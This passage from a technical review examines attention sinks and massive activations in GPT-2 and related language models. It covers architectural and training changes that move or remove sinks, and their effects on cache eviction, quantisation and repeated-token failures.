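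| **What removes the sink** | replacing $p_1$ with $p_2$, or swapping the EPE | removing the BOS token does not | no removal reported, only new sinks | masking weakens it |

The circuits are most similar in how they amplify. In each model, an early MLP enlarges a few coordinates at the first position, and the residual stream carries them forward. All four models also normalise the vector before each attention part and each MLP. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that massive activations and sinks occur together because of this arrangement, and that without it they no longer do.

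A sink doesn't need huge values. Peng and colleagues trained a model in which position 1 could use only 16 reserved coordinates and other positions could use only the rest. The sink rate rose from 54% to about 71%, while the vectors at position 1 stayed much shorter than in the ordinary model. This fits the earlier result for GPT-2 medium without LayerNorm.

The circuits differ most in what marks the sink's position, and these markers vary even more if we include other kinds of models. The survey by Su and colleagues also describes sinks at separator tokens in BERT and at background patches in image models. Those models have no causal mask forcing the first token to attend only to itself, so something else must mark their sinks.

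### Which edits could work elsewhere

Two of the edits to GPT-2 need parts that most newer models don't have. Setting the query bias to zero does nothing in a model without one, and a model with rotary encoding has no $p_1$ to replace. A natural next step is to try these edits on a model with both parts, such as OPT.

Editing the outlier coordinates is possible in more models, but they have to be found separately in each one. The effect on quality also varies by model. Zeroing the massive activations barely changes GPT-2's loss but breaks LLaMA-2-7B.

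Removing an MLP's output at position 1 eliminated the sink in LLaMA3-8B. This is the most promising edit to try in other models because it targets the stage the circuits share. The layer to edit differs between models.

Another possible edit, for models that rely on the mask, is to set $\lambda$ below 1 at position 1 in the formula that Li and colleagues used to create sinks. This would pull the position's attention output towards the average and might prevent the sink from forming. Li and colleagues' mask experiment would also be worth repeating in GPT-2. If GPT-2's circuit depends on $p_1$, blocking position 11 from attending to earlier tokens shouldn't create a sink there. If a sink appears anyway, GPT-2 has a second way of making one, and removing $p_1$ before training would probably not be enough to prevent it.

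## Training GPT-2-type models so that no sink forms

Leaving out one part of GPT-2's circuit before training may not prevent a sink, because training could build one from other parts. Heads seem to use the sink as an off switch, so another approach is to give them a different way to turn off. Among the methods that Su and colleagues survey, learnable attention biases give each head another place to put unwanted attention, while gates and modified softmax functions let a head's total attention weight fall below one.

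Training meant to prevent sinks can have three different outcomes. The massive activations can disappear while the first position still receives most of the attention. The sink can move, so that the heads' surplus attention goes somewhere else. Or the sink can disappear, so that no position receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. The first outcome is enough for storing activations in 8 bits, but it doesn't make attention maps more readable.

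### An extra key and value in each head

Sun and colleagues gave every head two learned vectors, a key $k'$ and a value $v'$, which are the same for every input. The head's output becomes

$$o_i=\frac{e^{q_ik'^{\top}/8}\,v'+\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{i\to j}/8}\,v_j}{e^{q_ik'^{\top}/8}+\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{i\to j}/8}}$$

These explicit key-value biases act like an extra token that exists only inside attention. It has no residual stream, so no MLP has to produce an unusual vector for it. The biases add 18,432 parameters to GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million.

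To test them, Sun's group used nanoGPT, an open-source reproduction of GPT-2, to train three versions of the model: the ordinary one, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one with the biases. After 50,000 steps, all three scored 3.04 on held-out text. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is almost certainly the loss, since OpenAI's GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.1 and a perplexity of 3.04 would mean a loss of only 1.1. The paper also gives the training total as roughly 2 billion tokens, which may be too low. Dial used 491,520 tokens per step with code based on nanoGPT, and 50,000 steps of that size would come to about 25 billion.

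Massive activations disappeared only in the model with the biases, where the largest values grew gradually from layer to layer. The model with a sink token still had massive activations, which makes sense because a sink token passes through the same layers as any other token, and those layers still have to make its vector stand out.

The biases moved the sink to the extra slot without removing it. Across 50 sentences of 30 tokens each, that slot received most of the attention, even in the first layer, where ordinary GPT-2 has only a weak sink.

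#### The learned key matters most

Sun's group also tried three simpler changes, and massive activations survived all of them:

- an extra slot whose key and value are both zero, which Evan Miller had proposed in 2023 as "softmax-off-by-one";
- one extra learned number per position in the queries and in the keys;
- a learned vector added to each head's output, outside the softmax.

The zero slot's score is always zero, so a head can put most of its attention there only by making the other scores very negative. If the other 1,023 positions have equal scores, the head has to lower their scaled scores to about −9.1 to put 90% of its attention on the slot. A learned key lets the head raise the slot's own score instead.

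The second change could in principle raise the first position's score without any massive activations. Perhaps they persisted because they also shrink that position's value vector, which a change to the scores can't do.

Gu and colleagues separated the roles of the key and the value in their small LLaMA-style models.

| Added to the model | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first token | Massive activations | Validation loss |
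|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.2% | yes | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.1% | 0.0% | yes, on the sink token | 3.72 |
| Key and value in each head | 72.8% | 0.0% | no | 3.72 |
| Key in each head, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | no | 3.72 |
| Value only, outside the softmax | – | 17.5% | yes | 3.73 |

The learned key alone is enough to prevent massive activations. The table also shows that about four times as many heads have a sink when the model has one built in. Either many heads in the ordinary model lack a good way to switch off, or heads use a built-in sink whenever one is available. The loss barely changed, so giving heads a better way to switch off would have helped very little at this model size.

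The slot works best when each head has its own. When all heads shared one key and value, the sink tended to return to the first token. Gu's group found that deleting the slot after training left no sink at the first position but made the model much worse.

#### A longer run and a larger model

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens of educational web text, with a BOS token before every document. The biases again made the largest activations much smaller. But the model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks which of several endings best continues a short passage.

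This result doesn't contradict Sun's, because two models can have the same average loss and still differ on a benchmark. It is not very strong evidence that the biases do harm. Successive checkpoints of one run share the same starting weights and data, so a gap that lasts throughout training is weaker evidence than a gap that appears with several random seeds.

The sink also moved in this GPT-2. The ordinary model concentrated its attention on the BOS token from the third layer on, while the model with biases put much of its attention on the extra slot.

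The method worked less well in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 100 billion tokens. The largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512, and average benchmark accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. In the paper's layers 3 to 6, just after the massive activations appear, attention went to the extra slot, but in later layers it returned to the BOS token.

The later heads' return to the BOS token may explain why the massive activations survived, since those heads still had to recognise the token. It is less clear why they returned to it. The heads in Gu's LLaMA-style models didn't, but those models were much smaller and had far less training. The constant BOS token can't be the whole reason, because Owen's GPT-2 had one as well.

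The definition of a massive activation also complicates this result, because it requires a value at least 1,000 times the median. With the biases, the largest activation in LLaMA-1B grew, but the median rose from 0.8 to 3.1, so the largest activation was only about 490 times the median. The biases succeeded by that criterion, but the paper counts the result as a failure, which seems more sensible.

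### Setting the first position's vector directly

Dial tried to relieve the MLPs of having to build the sink. In each layer of a GPT-2 model, he added a learned vector $w_l$ of 768 numbers that replaces the residual stream at the BOS token after the MLP:

$$r_1^{(l)}\leftarrow w_l$$

In principle, the model loses nothing from the override, because every text starts with the same BOS token, so the vector at position 1 is already constant in each layer. The override lets training set that constant directly, without pushing a few MLP weights to extreme values.

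He trained on OpenWebText and kept tokens from attending to other documents in the same input. The override model reached a loss below 3 within 14 billion tokens. Its values at the BOS token stayed between −3 and 3, a thousandth the size of those in OpenAI's GPT-2, but later tokens still attended substantially to the BOS token. After normalisation, the learned vectors had a few large coordinates and the rest were small, so they could serve the same purpose as massive activations. We would expect this if only the direction of the first position's vector matters to attention.

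We can't tell from these runs whether the override improves the model, because the three ordinary models Dial trained for comparison diverged at around 8 billion tokens. Two of them started from a checkpoint of the first at about 6 billion tokens, so the failures aren't independent. Dial suspected an error in his code, a fragile learning rate or an unlucky start. As the models diverged, their activations grew uncontrollably and the sink faded, and either change could have been a symptom of the problem.

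Two runs that continued from OpenAI's weights, one with the override and one without, give a fairer comparison, and their losses behaved similarly. Dial later wrote that a simple application of these ideas had set a record in a contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible, at 171 seconds on eight H100 GPUs. Contest entries usually combine many changes, so the record doesn't isolate the effect of this one.

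### When the extra slot is empty

An even simpler slot has no key or value at all, only a learned score $b_h$ for each head. The score adds a term to the denominator of the softmax, and the weights on real tokens then sum to less than one. This design therefore belongs to both strategies. A proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) makes the connection exact. In the notation used here,

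$$\alpha'_{i\to j}=\frac{e^{s_{i\to j}/8}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{i\to m}/8}}=g_i\,\alpha_{i\to j},\qquad g_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(b_h-\ln\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{i\to m}/8}\right)}$$

The result is ordinary attention multiplied by a gate $g_i$ between zero and one. This gate works like the one that the first position provides in ordinary GPT-2, except that $b_h$ is fixed after training, so neurons can't adjust it from token to token. The gate therefore varies only with how well the real tokens match.

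*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compared this "sink logit" with other designs in models of four sizes, using three random seeds for each. At 124 million parameters, the first position in the ordinary model received 6.0% of the attention, and its value vector was 0.42 times the usual length. With the sink logit, the first position received 0.5%, its value vector had a normal length, and the empty slot received 31%. The loss fell by 0.0052, with a standard error of 0.0025.

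At 350 million parameters, the slot took 53% and the loss improved by 0.0103 on average. Most of that improvement came from one seed (the three gains were 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026), so the benefit is uncertain. The sink logit seems to do no harm at these sizes. But the sinks in Wang's ordinary models were weak, at 6% to 11% on inputs of about a thousand tokens, so the results don't directly show how much a model with a sink as strong as GPT-2's would gain.

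Whether the sink logit removes the sink or only moves it depends partly on how "sink" is defined. No real token acts as a sink any more, and no token's value vector has to be reserved for that role. But the heads still put a large share of their attention weight on one fixed target, the sink logit.

### Attention that doesn't have to sum to one

Sigmoid attention drops the competition between tokens altogether. Each weight depends only on its own score:

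$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{s_{i\to j}}{8}\right)v_j$$

A head can turn itself off by giving every token a low score. In a long input, the scores must be quite low, because a score of zero gives each token a weight of one half. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the scaled scores must be about −7 to keep the total weight near one.

To compare these models with softmax models, Gu and colleagues divided each attention weight by the total before computing the usual sink rate. In a small model the rate was 0.44%, compared with 18.2% for softmax. When they trained the model again with this division built in, the rate was 30.2%. The difference therefore comes from requiring the weights to sum to one, rather than from the shape of the sigmoid. Another function without normalisation also had a low sink rate, 0.8%.

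At one billion parameters, sigmoid attention still had almost no sinks (2.5%, compared with 45.1% for softmax) and no massive activations. Its validation loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax. In the small models, sigmoid attention had the lower loss, also by 0.03. These are single runs, so the reversal may be noise, but it leaves open whether sigmoid attention leads to higher loss in larger models.

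#### Gating the output of each head

Gated attention keeps the softmax and multiplies the result by a factor that the model computes from the attending token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants. Their simplest effective one has a single gate per head:

$$o'_{i,h}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(x_i\,w_h\right)\,o_{i,h}$$

Here $w_h$ is a learned vector. In the best variant, a matrix replaces $w_h$, so each coordinate of the output gets its own gate. The attention weights still sum to one, but a head whose gate is near zero contributes almost nothing wherever it attends, so it doesn't need an empty token to attend to.

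Most of the variants had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active for any one token. They trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and the perplexity is an average over several kinds of text.

| Version | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| More query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5 | 53.3 |
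| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| One gate per coordinate | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 201 million | 5.801 | 60.1 | 53.2 |

Adding a similar number of parameters elsewhere helped much less. The gain was smaller in the longest test, which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, with narrower MLPs to offset the parameters added by the gates. Perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, a difference in loss of only 0.008. The gates also made training more stable. In one setting with a high learning rate, only the ungated model diverged.

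The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the mean largest activation also dropped in the same work, from about 1,053 to about 94. This is the clearest case in a large model where both the sink and the massive activations are nearly gone.

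The results with shared gates suggest that the models improved for reasons other than the sink's disappearance. Shared gates left 30.1% of the attention on the first token and still achieved about 85% of the perplexity gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the gate's nonlinearity, which makes the otherwise linear path from values to output more expressive.

Wang also got most of the improvement in loss without removing the sink. One of his designs computes a gate for each token from that token's value alone, so the gate can't respond to the query. It lowered the loss of the 124-million-parameter model by 0.0091, more than the sink logit did, while the first position kept 7.1% of the attention. Adding the sink logit to this gate brought the total reduction to 0.0106.

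*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested what the gate has to depend on, using Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters.

| Gate | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| One per head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One for all heads, computed from the current vector | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| One per head, fixed after training | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
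| Computed from the position alone | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Computed from the token's embedding alone | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

A gate replaces the sink only if it is specific to one head and responds to the current context. This is good evidence for the off-switch account, because a constant factor can also shrink a head's output but can't turn it on and off as needed. Perplexity hardly changed, so a model of this size evidently performs as well without a sink.

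Adding a gate to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take about 110,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the model. Training the gated model alongside an ordinary GPT-2, with several seeds, would show whether the result carries over to GPT-2, where the position vectors and query biases make it easy for a sink to form.

#### What production models use

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have a sink logit in each head. Wang measured the 20-billion-parameter version and found that 34% to 48% of its attention goes to the empty slot and that the value vector at the first position has an ordinary length. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-Next models use the output gate instead, according to the published version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025).

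By September 2026, Wang could cite more production models with output gates, as well as research designs that gate both the values and the output. Adoption suggests that the changes add little overhead and don't harm performance, but a company may choose a gate to stabilize training or lower loss rather than to remove the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also cautions that the gating experiments used ordinary softmax models, whereas newer deployed models often have a different architecture.

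### Changing where the model normalises

GPT-2 and most of its successors normalise only the input to each attention part and MLP, which researchers call the pre-norm design. Nothing limits the output, so a single MLP can add a value in the thousands. "Sandwich" normalisation adds a second step after each part:

$$r\leftarrow r+\mathrm{Norm}\big(F(\mathrm{Norm}(r))\big)$$

where $F$ is the attention part or the MLP. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, no coordinate can exceed 64 after normalisation (before any learned gain), so a huge value can build up only over many steps.

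*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compared this with other changes in its 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training set-up | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with only queries and keys normalised on the input side | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a tanh of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
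| Pre-norm, loss counted only from position 1,024 on | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The first four rows again show that a model can have a strong sink without huge values. The tanh version is especially informative because it treats each coordinate separately, so a large value in one can't shrink the others. The mechanism that makes GPT-2's first position so distinctive therefore can't operate, but the sink still formed on the first token. Owen and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced normalisation with tanh in LLaMA-1B. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47 and accuracy from 50.3% to 49.9%, while attention remained concentrated, though less so.

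Limiting the size of the weights during training also works, at least partly. In the same LLaMA-1B model, regularly rescaling the weights to a target variance lowered the largest activation to 235 and raised accuracy to 52.5%, but the sink remained.

The last row shows the reverse, with far fewer sinks but an activation ten times as large. The researchers conclude that heads use sinks mainly to ignore distant text when nearby text is enough, which matters less when every prediction has a long context. The measurement may be flawed, though. They computed the sink rate on sentences sampled from web text, and if these were shorter than 1,024 tokens, they tested the model at positions where it had never learned to predict. Measuring the sink only on queries after position 1,024 would settle this.

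The result also fits poorly with the experiments by Barbero and his co-authors, in which longer training inputs produced more sinks. The two studies changed different things, since Barbero's models still had to make predictions early in the text. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also varied the maximum length alone, and the sink rate was 42.1% at 256 tokens and 46.0% at 4,096. Input length seems to matter less in that set-up than Barbero's results suggest.

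### Does training rebuild the sink?

Ran-Milo and colleagues expect a model to form a sink during training, using whatever components it has. The runs above are a better test of this than comparisons between existing models, because most of the runs change one thing at a time.

| Change before training | Massive activations | Sink |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sink token | move to the new token | moves to the new token |
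| Key-value biases in GPT-2 | gone | moves to the extra slot |
| Key-value biases in LLaMA-1B | stay | moves in a few layers, then returns to the BOS token |
| Dial's override | gone | stays |
| Sandwich normalisation or tanh | much smaller | stays |
| Loss only on late positions | grow | mostly gone |
| Sigmoid attention | gone | gone |
| Context-dependent gate in each head | mostly gone | mostly gone |

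When a change only removes a part that helps to make the sink, the prediction does well. In another example, from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, all of a model's MLPs were replaced by more attention layers, and 73.9% of its heads had a sink, compared with 69.3% in a model with GPT-2's type of MLP. A language model trained on ordinary text therefore doesn't need MLPs to form a sink. The largest activation in the attention-only model was 637, well below the usual 3,818, because attention layers built it up gradually.

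Sun's training runs may also test whether the sink needs a query bias. NanoGPT's default settings omit biases from both the linear layers and the LayerNorms. If Sun and colleagues kept those defaults, as their description suggests, their ordinary GPT-2 had neither $b_Q$ nor the LayerNorm offset that could replace it. It still developed massive activations and concentrated its attention on them. The query bias would then be the part of the circuit most clearly shown to be replaceable in GPT-2, even though zeroing it in a model already trained with it removes more than half of the sink. The settings can be checked in their public code.

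The prediction does badly when a change gives heads another way to turn off. The gated and sigmoid models still had the MLPs, residual stream and causal mask from which a sink can form, but they mostly didn't develop one during training. Ran-Milo and colleagues may be right about how easily training produces a sink, but that only matters if a sink is useful to the model.

LLaMA-1B is the main exception, since its later heads went back to attending to the BOS token even though each had its own slot. Head size also affects whether sinks form. Reducing each head in the 7-billion-parameter model from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink rate from 46.0% to 4.1%, without giving the heads any new way to switch off. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* suggests that small heads have too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from ordinary keys. Perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3, so shrinking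 the heads is a poor way to remove a sink, but the result shows that training can't always rebuild one. GPT-2's heads have 64 dimensions, and at that size the 7-billion-parameter model's sink rate was still 37.7%.

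## Effects on robustness: long contexts, low precision and repeated tokens

A model without a sink can match an ordinary model's average loss and still behave differently on very long texts, at low numerical precision or on a word repeated hundreds of times. Most evidence on these conditions comes from models other than GPT-2.

### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

While generating text, a language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This key-value cache grows with the text. The simplest way to limit it is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent tokens and discards the oldest, starting with the sink.

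Xiao and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent. When line breaks replaced the first four tokens, perplexity was 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly matters.

The softmax explains why the damage can be so large. After the first position leaves the cache, the remaining weights must sum to one by themselves:

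$$\alpha'_{i\to j}=\frac{\alpha_{i\to j}}{1-\alpha_{i\to1}}$$

If a head gave the sink 90% of its attention, removing the sink makes every other weight ten times as large. A head that had added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds its full output.

The damage varies greatly between models. The table shows perplexities on a longer text, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for LLaMA-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

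| Model | No initial tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four tokens, although only LLaMA-2-7B clearly benefits from more than one here.

These tests remove the sink from models that learned to use it. To see whether training changes the result, the same group trained three models with 160 million parameters each: an ordinary one, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one with the zero slot described earlier.

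| Version | None kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Zero slot | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |

The model with a learned sink token needs only that token, but if the token is dropped, it breaks much more badly than the ordinary model. In the last row, the first token kept is presumably the zero slot, which takes no memory and never has to leave the cache. The model in that row still does better when a few real initial tokens are kept too, so the slot seems to have replaced the sink only partly.

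Gated attention is the best evidence that a model without a sink can be more robust on long inputs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that a gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, at 128,000 tokens, while the ungated model scored 31.7. Both were trained on shorter inputs. Gates also help in ways unrelated to the sink, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing it.

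#### Sliding windows against linear attention

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) tests a sliding window with sinks on models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and compares it with linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. An existing model usually needs further training to use linear attention, but none to use the window.

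A 64-token window that included the first four tokens of the text kept 99.0% of the models' average score on six short benchmarks. The best linear method kept 99.1% after training on 350 to 700 million tokens. One of the eleven models, QwQ-32B, has identical scores with and without the window on all six benchmarks. This looks like an error, but excluding the model would barely change the average.

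Short benchmarks put little strain on a model's memory. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on harder tests are less even:

| Test | Full attention | Window of 512 with sinks | Linear attention (LoLCATs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 50.8 | 49.2 | 0.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 34.8 | 36.0 | 14.0 |
| RULER (long contexts) | 98.9 | 24.5 | 0.9 |

With a window of 64, the GSM8K score was only 2.7. Keeping the sink prevents the collapse that Xiao and colleagues found, but it can't restore information that has left the window. The study didn't test a window without sinks, so it doesn't measure how much the four initial tokens contribute.

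#### What GPT-2's 1,024 positions change

Xiao and colleagues' method doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache rather than in the text. If the cache holds tokens 1 to 4 and 7 to 9, and the model is processing token 10, these eight tokens get positions 1 to 8. Renumbering is easy in a model with rotary encoding, because the model can cache keys before rotating them and then apply the rotation at each step.

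GPT-2 adds the position vector before the first layer, so every cached key and value depends on it. Renumbering a token therefore requires recomputing its keys and values in all 12 layers. Without renumbering, GPT-2 must stop at 1,024 tokens, because its position table has no vector for position 1,025.

The straightforward way to run GPT-2 on a longer text is to reprocess the most recent tokens from scratch. The first token of each new window then gets $p_1$ and becomes the new sink, since GPT-2's sink hardly depends on which token is there. This avoids the collapse but is slow. In the models Xiao and colleagues timed, keeping the sink in the cache was up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the window.

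Eviction could still harm GPT-2 within its 1,024 positions, for example on a device with room for only 256 cached tokens. If every head gave position 1 the average weight of 0.563, evicting it would multiply the other weights by about 2.3. This factor would be much larger in the heads with the strongest sinks.

### Low precision

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. A simple 8-bit scheme divides a group of numbers by a common step $s$, rounds to whole numbers and multiplies back:

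$$\hat x=s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{\max|x|}{127}$$

The largest number in the group sets the step size for all the others. The table shows the effect on four ordinary values, with and without a fifth value of 3,000. The 4-bit version uses 7 in place of 127.

| Original value | 8 bits, without the 3,000 | 8 bits, with the 3,000 | 4 bits, without the 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
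| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.90 |
| −1.30 | −1.31 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 2.10 | 2.10 | 0 | 2.10 |

One outlier does more damage here than halving the number of bits. There are two remedies: prevent the outlier, or store it separately.

#### GPT-2 at 8 and 4 bits

*From Attention to Activation* has the most direct measurements of how low precision affects GPT-2. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised perplexity from 37.8 to 4,456 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and from 23.2 to 7,982 in GPT-2 XL. This test rounds only the weights, so huge activations can't be the direct cause. But in models the researchers trained themselves, the largest weights belonged to the same coordinates as the outlier activations, and large weights make the rounding steps coarser, just as large activations do.

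They then trained GPT-2-type models with both the zero slot and OrthoAdam, a version of the usual Adam training algorithm. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which the researchers believe lets a few coordinates grow very large. OrthoAdam computes these adjustments in a randomly rotated coordinate system and then rotates the update back.

The table covers the models with 130 million parameters. The third column gives the share of cases in which a head attends most to the first position.

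| Version | Perplexity | First position gets most attention | Largest activation at position 1 | Perplexity at 8 bits | Perplexity with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 22.9 | 52.7% | 7,018 | 46.5 | 679.9 |
| Zero slot only | 22.7 | 2.4% | 1,134 | no data | no data |
| OrthoAdam only | 23.1 | 42.4% | 4,285 | no data | no data |
| Both | 22.8 | 1.9% | 318 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

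The 8-bit column shows results for the coarsest scheme, which rounds the weights and both the inputs and outputs of each linear layer. Leaving the outputs unrounded lowered the ordinary model's perplexity from 46.5 to 28.3. This makes sense because normalisation shrinks the huge values before they enter a layer, but an MLP that creates such a value outputs it at full size.

The model with both changes is far more robust to quantisation, with almost the same perplexity. But the paper didn't test quantisation on the two models with only one change each, so the gain could come from removing the sink, the outliers or both.

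#### Whether the sink has to go

A shorter set of runs in the same paper suggests that, with this method, removing the sink reduces the largest activations. OrthoAdam's largest activation was 43.5 with the zero slot and 726 without it, when the sink stayed. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) likewise traces outliers to heads learning to output almost nothing.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained it with a different algorithm, Muon, which gives an update the same strength in every direction it affects. They also replaced the separate normalisation gains with a single one and added matrices that spread large embedding values over many coordinates.

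After 100 billion training tokens, their model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks and an Adam-trained model averaged 41.5. With weights and activations in 4 bits, their model scored 37.9 and the Adam-trained one scored 26.5. Their model was only about 2% slower to train. It had no outliers, but it still had attention sinks.

So a model can become much more robust at low precision and still keep its sink. The GPT-2 medium model without LayerNorm likewise lost its oversized vector but kept most of its sinks. The OrthoAdam result probably reflects that method more than sinks in general.

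#### Isolating the outlier

Other methods keep the sink and its huge values but separate them from everything else. *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) puts sinks in front of the input so that later tokens have fewer outliers. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) describes two cache-compression methods, KVSink and InnerQ, that protect the sink tokens or store them at higher precision.

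GPT-2 seems well suited to this approach. If every input starts with the same BOS token, the keys and values at position 1 never change, so they can be computed once at full precision and reused. Storing that position in 16 bits and the other 1,023 in 8 would make a full cache 0.1% larger than storing them all in 8. The approach wouldn't solve the whole problem, though, because *From Attention to Activation* also finds smaller outliers at later positions in GPT-2 medium, and the large weights would remain.

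### Repeated tokens

When asked to repeat one word many times, some language models eventually drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the circuit that creates the attention sink in LLaMA and Mistral models.

These models have no position vectors, so they detect the first token from its attention, which goes only to itself. Suppose ten ordinary tokens precede $n$ copies of the word "poem", and a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly. At the last "poem", the ordinary tokens receive $10/(10+n)$ of the attention, which is half after ten copies but only 1% after 990. The rest goes to the copies of "poem", whose value vectors are identical and so average to that same vector. With many copies, the head's output at the last "poem" is therefore almost what it would be if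 "poem" were the first token, attending only to itself.

Yona and colleagues prove that this convergence carries through all the layers. For a fixed prefix, the difference in the first attention layer's output shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The next MLP produces the same kind of huge vector for the repeated token as for a first token, and later heads attend to it as a sink. In LLaMA-2-7B, the main hidden unit responsible is number 7890 in the second layer, which also appears in the earlier account of that model's sink.

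The false sinks appeared after about 450 copies of the token in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in LLaMA-3-8B. Some words never triggered the failure in LLaMA-2, so the explanation is incomplete.

#### The repair

The repair keeps the sink at the first position and prevents new ones. It records the activity of the responsible hidden unit at the second position, where the unit is normally quiet, and uses that value at every later position, leaving the first position's value unchanged.

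Yona and colleagues show examples in which the repaired model no longer drifts, but they don't report a success rate. They call the repair's effect on five ordinary benchmarks negligible. LLaMA-2-7B's scores changed by less than one point on each, while Mistral-7B's fell by between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five, a drop that seems small but consistent.

The repair probably depends on a BOS token or other text coming before the repeated tokens. Gu and colleagues prove that, in models without position vectors, if the input consists only of copies of one word, the second position has the same vector as the first. The recorded value would then be the one that creates a sink.

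Removing the sink would be another option, since a model that doesn't enlarge the first token's vector can't enlarge a repeated token's by mistake. But repeated tokens would still become hard to tell from a single token, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector. Yona and colleagues say their repair doesn't fully solve the problem either.

#### Why GPT-2 may be spared

The proof assumes that position affects only the queries and keys. GPT-2 adds the position vector to the residual stream, so position also affects the values. The five-hundredth copy of "poem" has $p_{500}$ added to it, and averaging hundreds of different position vectors doesn't produce $p_1$. GPT-2's sink depends on $p_1$, so repetition shouldn't create a false sink.

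The sink rates on repeated tokens given earlier support this, because GPT-2 XL kept most of its sinks while the LLaMA and Mistral models lost theirs. But that test measured attention to the first position, not the model's output, so GPT-2 could still fail to repeat a word correctly for some other reason.

A comment under *the curious case of the bos token* suggests that special handling of the sink makes models brittle on repeated tokens. For GPT-2, removing that handling in the wrong way may be the larger risk. A GPT-2 trained without position vectors has a weaker sink, but it would have to detect the first token through the causal mask, and repeated tokens can produce a similar signal.

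### The missing tests on GPT-2

We found no test of how OpenAI's GPT-2 handles long contexts, low precision or repeated tokens after sink removal. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured only attention, at full precision and mainly on 40-token inputs. The quantisation results for GPT-2-type models are the closest evidence, but those models lacked a sink and were also trained with a different algorithm, so the results don't isolate the effect of removing the sink.

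Replacing $p_1$ with $p_2$ would again be a good first edit. One could then evict position 1 from the cache partway through a text, in both the edited and the original model. If eviction is harmful because of the sink, it should harm the edited model much less.

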